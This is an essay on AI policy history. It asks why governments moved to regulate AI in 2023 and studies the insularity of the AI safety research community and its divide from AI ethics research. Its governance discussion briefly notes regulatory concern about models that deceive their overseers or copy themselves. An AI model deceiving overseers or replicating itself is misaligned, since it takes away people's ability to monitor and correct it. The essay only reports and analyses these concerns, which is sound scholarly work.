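Legal force did not guarantee that a measure would survive. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. The British institute, which has no power to compel anyone, has outlasted a change of governing party in 2024 and a change of prime minister in 2026, and its budget is growing. The difference has more to do with procedure than with merit. A new president can revoke an order with a signature, but closing an institute means dismissing experts whom ministers have come to rely on. The American institute also survived, under new names and with much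 less money. Some of the order's wording survived too, since California adopted its threshold of 10²⁶ operations eight months after Trump revoked it.

### Three explanations of 2023

Governments may have acted in 2023, rather than in 2016 or 2021, because researchers had spent a decade laying the groundwork. If so, the rules of 2023 should contain ideas that researchers had prepared earlier, and the governments with the best access to those researchers should have moved first. The evidence supports the first prediction. The American definition of a dangerous model mentions deception of its overseers, the EU's recitals mention alignment, and both governments worried about models that copy themselves.

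The second prediction fails. In 2016 White House officials consulted AI safety researchers and borrowed from their work, but still concluded that superintelligence should hardly affect current policy. Britain had safety researchers at Oxford and Cambridge and a sympathetic passage in its 2021 strategy, yet in March 2023 its ministers thought it was too early to make rules for large models. The groundwork may also have been more limited than it seems. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) described AI safety as "still a nascent research community" without a conference of its own.

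Another explanation is that the shock of ChatGPT made governments change course. If so, they would have done it at about the same time, soon after November 2022, whatever they had read before. This explanation fits the timing better than any other. Britain turned from promoting AI to studying its dangers within three months of its white paper, and no scientific discovery in those months explains the change.

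The EU is the difficult case for this explanation, because its bill and even a draft article on general-purpose AI predated ChatGPT. ChatGPT can explain why Parliament added duties for the largest models, but not why the bill existed. It also does not explain which risks governments chose to worry about. Voters had seen a program that wrote essays and made up facts, but officials responded with rules about biological weapons and loss of control. Earlier shocks had led to rules about their causes. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) gives the example of a law on AI in job interviews, which it links to incidents involving discrimination, opacity and surveillance. Someone had to connect chatbots to catastrophic risks, and AI safety researchers had been doing so for years.

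The last explanation is that the leading companies wanted governments to act. If it were right, governments would have adopted what these companies requested and dropped what they resisted. Several measures fit. The White House promises were voluntary, the British institute could test a model only with its owner's permission, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had argued for a summit in Britain before Sunak announced one. But Altman asked Congress for licences and did not get them, and the EU imposed duties, backed by fines, despite lobbying by OpenAI and resistance from France, Germany and Italy. The companies also wanted different things, since Meta gave its models away and would have suffered from licensing. The 2016 report hardly tests this explanation, because no company yet had a chatbot to protect.

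Some of the companies' harshest critics doubt that self-interest is the full explanation. Hendrix (2024) interviewed Émile Torres, who worked on AI safety before turning against the movement behind it, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Torres argued that the profit motive is at most half of the explanation, because the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic already believed, when they started their companies, that superintelligence would transform the world. If Torres is right, a founder's request for regulation may be both sincere and profitable, and nobody can separate the two motives by reading the request.

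In Kingdon's model, these explanations are parts of one account. ChatGPT made the problem visible to the public, researchers supplied proposals, and the politics became more favourable because companies were willing to accept some rules and Sunak was looking for an international role. In 2016 the proposals were mostly for more research, few voters feared a program that played Go, and an election was weeks away. At least one safety researcher, Dan Hendrycks, had thought about timing in similar terms. In June 2022, a year before he published the extinction statement, he co-wrote *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which advised researchers to prepare "tools and ideas for use in times of crisis". It quoted an economist's remark that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change.

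The EU fits Kingdon's Washington model less well. A Commission proposal can stay on the agenda for years, so the EU's window was already open when ChatGPT was released. The closest parallel is Kefauver's drug bill, but thalidomide mainly helped an older proposal to pass, whereas ChatGPT led legislators to write new rules for the technology itself.

A model that can accommodate so much is hard to refute, but 2026 is a tougher test of it than 2023. The break-in at Hugging Face was more alarming than a chatbot, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed their employees' request for the means to slow down. The groundwork was also better. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of agreement among researchers from around the world, researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and known how to mitigate them for years.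 All three explanations predict firm action in Washington, but the result by the end of November was a voluntary accord.

Kingdon could answer that the politics was missing under Trump. That is plausible, but the explanation is circular if "politics" just means whatever explains a failure. ChatGPT probably had the most influence on when governments acted in 2023, while the earlier groundwork did more to shape what they adopted. The companies' interests help to explain why so much of the result was voluntary. The EU was already working on a law for its own reasons.

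### A community seen from outside

"Groundwork" is a flattering word for the activity before 2023, much of which Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe as a close community reproducing its own beliefs. Their study, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. Ahmed told Hendrix that they began in 2022 because the FTX Future Fund was about to give far more money to a group she had known since graduate school. They wondered whether the subject would still matter if the community dissolved within a year. The community grew despite FTX's collapse.

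They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares both values and methods of producing knowledge. They looked at how it works in four places, which Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they did the research, lists in a notice of a talk:

- web forums and career advice, which draw in newcomers and point them towards jobs;
- forecasting, which attaches dates and probabilities to advanced AI;
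- AI safety research itself;
- prize competitions, which reward people for working on questions the community cares about.

The study opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the debates on the forums, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads papers on the same forums about how to make such models safe. Nobody directs her, and each step is sensible if one accepts the one before. If a few hundred people follow similar paths, companies, universities and policy organisations will employ people who have read the same things and share many of the same friends. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that this dispersal guarantees the community a continuing voice in debates about AI, and that nobody can properly judge its claims without understanding the moral convictions behind them.

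This description is convincing, and it matches the recurring names in the table. It does not show that the beliefs are false, because people can learn true things from their friends. It also does not show that AI safety is unusually closed, because many fields recruit students, make forecasts and award prizes, and Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth.

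Their own study also came from a group of like-minded researchers. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue*, argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. They collected papers that had struggled to get published elsewhere and had the contributors review one another's work. The earlier rejections may well have been unfair, but critics of AI safety complain about the same use of like-minded reviewers in that field.

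Ahmed also described professors who had used FTX grants to buy themselves out of teaching and thought of the money as just another grant. She saw this as a failure to ask what the donors wanted. After the 2015 grants, Open Philanthropy had worried about the opposite, that the money would lead researchers to relabel their work without changing it.

People close to the field have made similar complaints. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* appeared in Transformer, which discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The article reports that Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and that the people who give grants, build models and test them often share offices, friends and homes. For instance, METR, a leading independent tester of AI models, emerged from a research centre founded by Paul Christiano.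 He then became head of safety at the American government's institute, and he is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving.

People in the field defend these practices as faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in the rest of the world. Another researcher said that hiring someone he already knew was easier than vetting a stranger. Bypassing conferences and hiring acquaintances are reasonable in individual cases but harmful when everyone does them. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety keep rediscovering methods published years ago, because they don't take part in the conferences where they would hear about them.

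Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of eight principles to make safety research easier to check. In a pilot study he scored ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. Ten papers are very few. When a sample of ten contains no examples, the usual upper limit for the true rate, at 95% confidence, is

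3.84 / (10 + 3.84) ≈ 28%

so the practice could still be fairly common. The test was also harsh, since a paper that announces a result can hardly cite someone else's replication of it, and Navaie did not score ordinary AI papers for comparison. But a field that wants governments to act on its findings has a particular need for outsiders to confirm them.

### How rarely the two camps write together

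If the safety community is insular, its members should seldom write papers with AI ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller tested this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, presented at a conference in 2026. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model judged relevant to safety or ethics. About 45% of these used only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9% both.

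They then linked any two people who had written a paper together, excluding anyone with only one paper, and found that 83.1% of the links joined people on the same side. If the sides were equal in size and had no effect on who worked together, the figure would be about half. Of the pairs with one person from each side, 16.9% were connected by a chain of no more than five co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

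Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on one subject, but 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record. A joint paper counts towards the label of everyone who wrote it, so a person with only safety papers and a person with only ethics papers can never be co-authors. The links that cross the divide must therefore involve people with mixed records, whom Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned to the side each person leaned towards. Most researchers evidently lean one way, but fewer work in isolation from the other side than the 83.1% suggests.

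Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the camps depends on a small elite, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88% of the shortest chains between the two sides. With shuffled labels, the figure was 86%. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from the network's structure, in which a few prolific authors connect the rest, rather than from the divide between safety and ethics. Co-authorship data also leave out contact between people who read and cite each other but don't write together.

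### Agreement without shared reasons

Before the arguments of 2023, Stix and Maas suggested that the camps could cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed the idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement* from constitutional law, in which people agree on what to do without having to agree on why. Such an agreement suits cases where a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. They cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a precedent, since its supporters did not share a theory of where rights come from.

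Rules against AI-generated disinformation, for example, can attract support from people with different concerns. One person may support them because fake videos already hurt people, and another because a society that cannot tell what is true will handle a later AI catastrophe badly. Similarly, FLI and its strongest critics both supported watermarking AI-generated content in 2023.

Different groups can also agree on the word "safety" without defining it in the same way, which is why Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls it a "boundary object". Biden's order covered both civil rights and biological weapons under that heading. But a model could satisfy the White House's 2022 blueprint for AI rights and fail the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, or the reverse, because the blueprint treated safety largely as preventing everyday harms such as discrimination, while the bill was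 about mass casualties and huge financial damage.

Stix and Maas had already warned that a careless agreement might settle on vague principles, which would hide the disagreement without producing a policy. They added that even a good agreement could break unexpectedly because nobody had worked out its limits. The British institute illustrates the second danger. When ministers dropped its work on bias in 2025, researchers who had accepted the institute for different reasons had no shared argument for keeping that work.

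Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, prefer to start from shared research problems. They distinguish four ways of handling the divide: attacking the other side, ignoring it, sharing a venue while talking past each other, and "critical bridging", which means stating the disagreements openly and looking for work that both sides need. In 3,550 papers, about half from each camp, they found common concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Roytburg and Miller suggest a concrete project, a single test that a model passes only if it resists attempts to get round its safeguards and treats different groups of people fairly.

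Such projects would give the camps more reason to work together, but they would not settle which bill a minister should introduce first. Agreement among researchers also has limited effect when governments disagree. Stix and Maas name military AI as a field where people with near-term and long-term concerns had already cooperated for years, but governments have still not agreed on a binding treaty.
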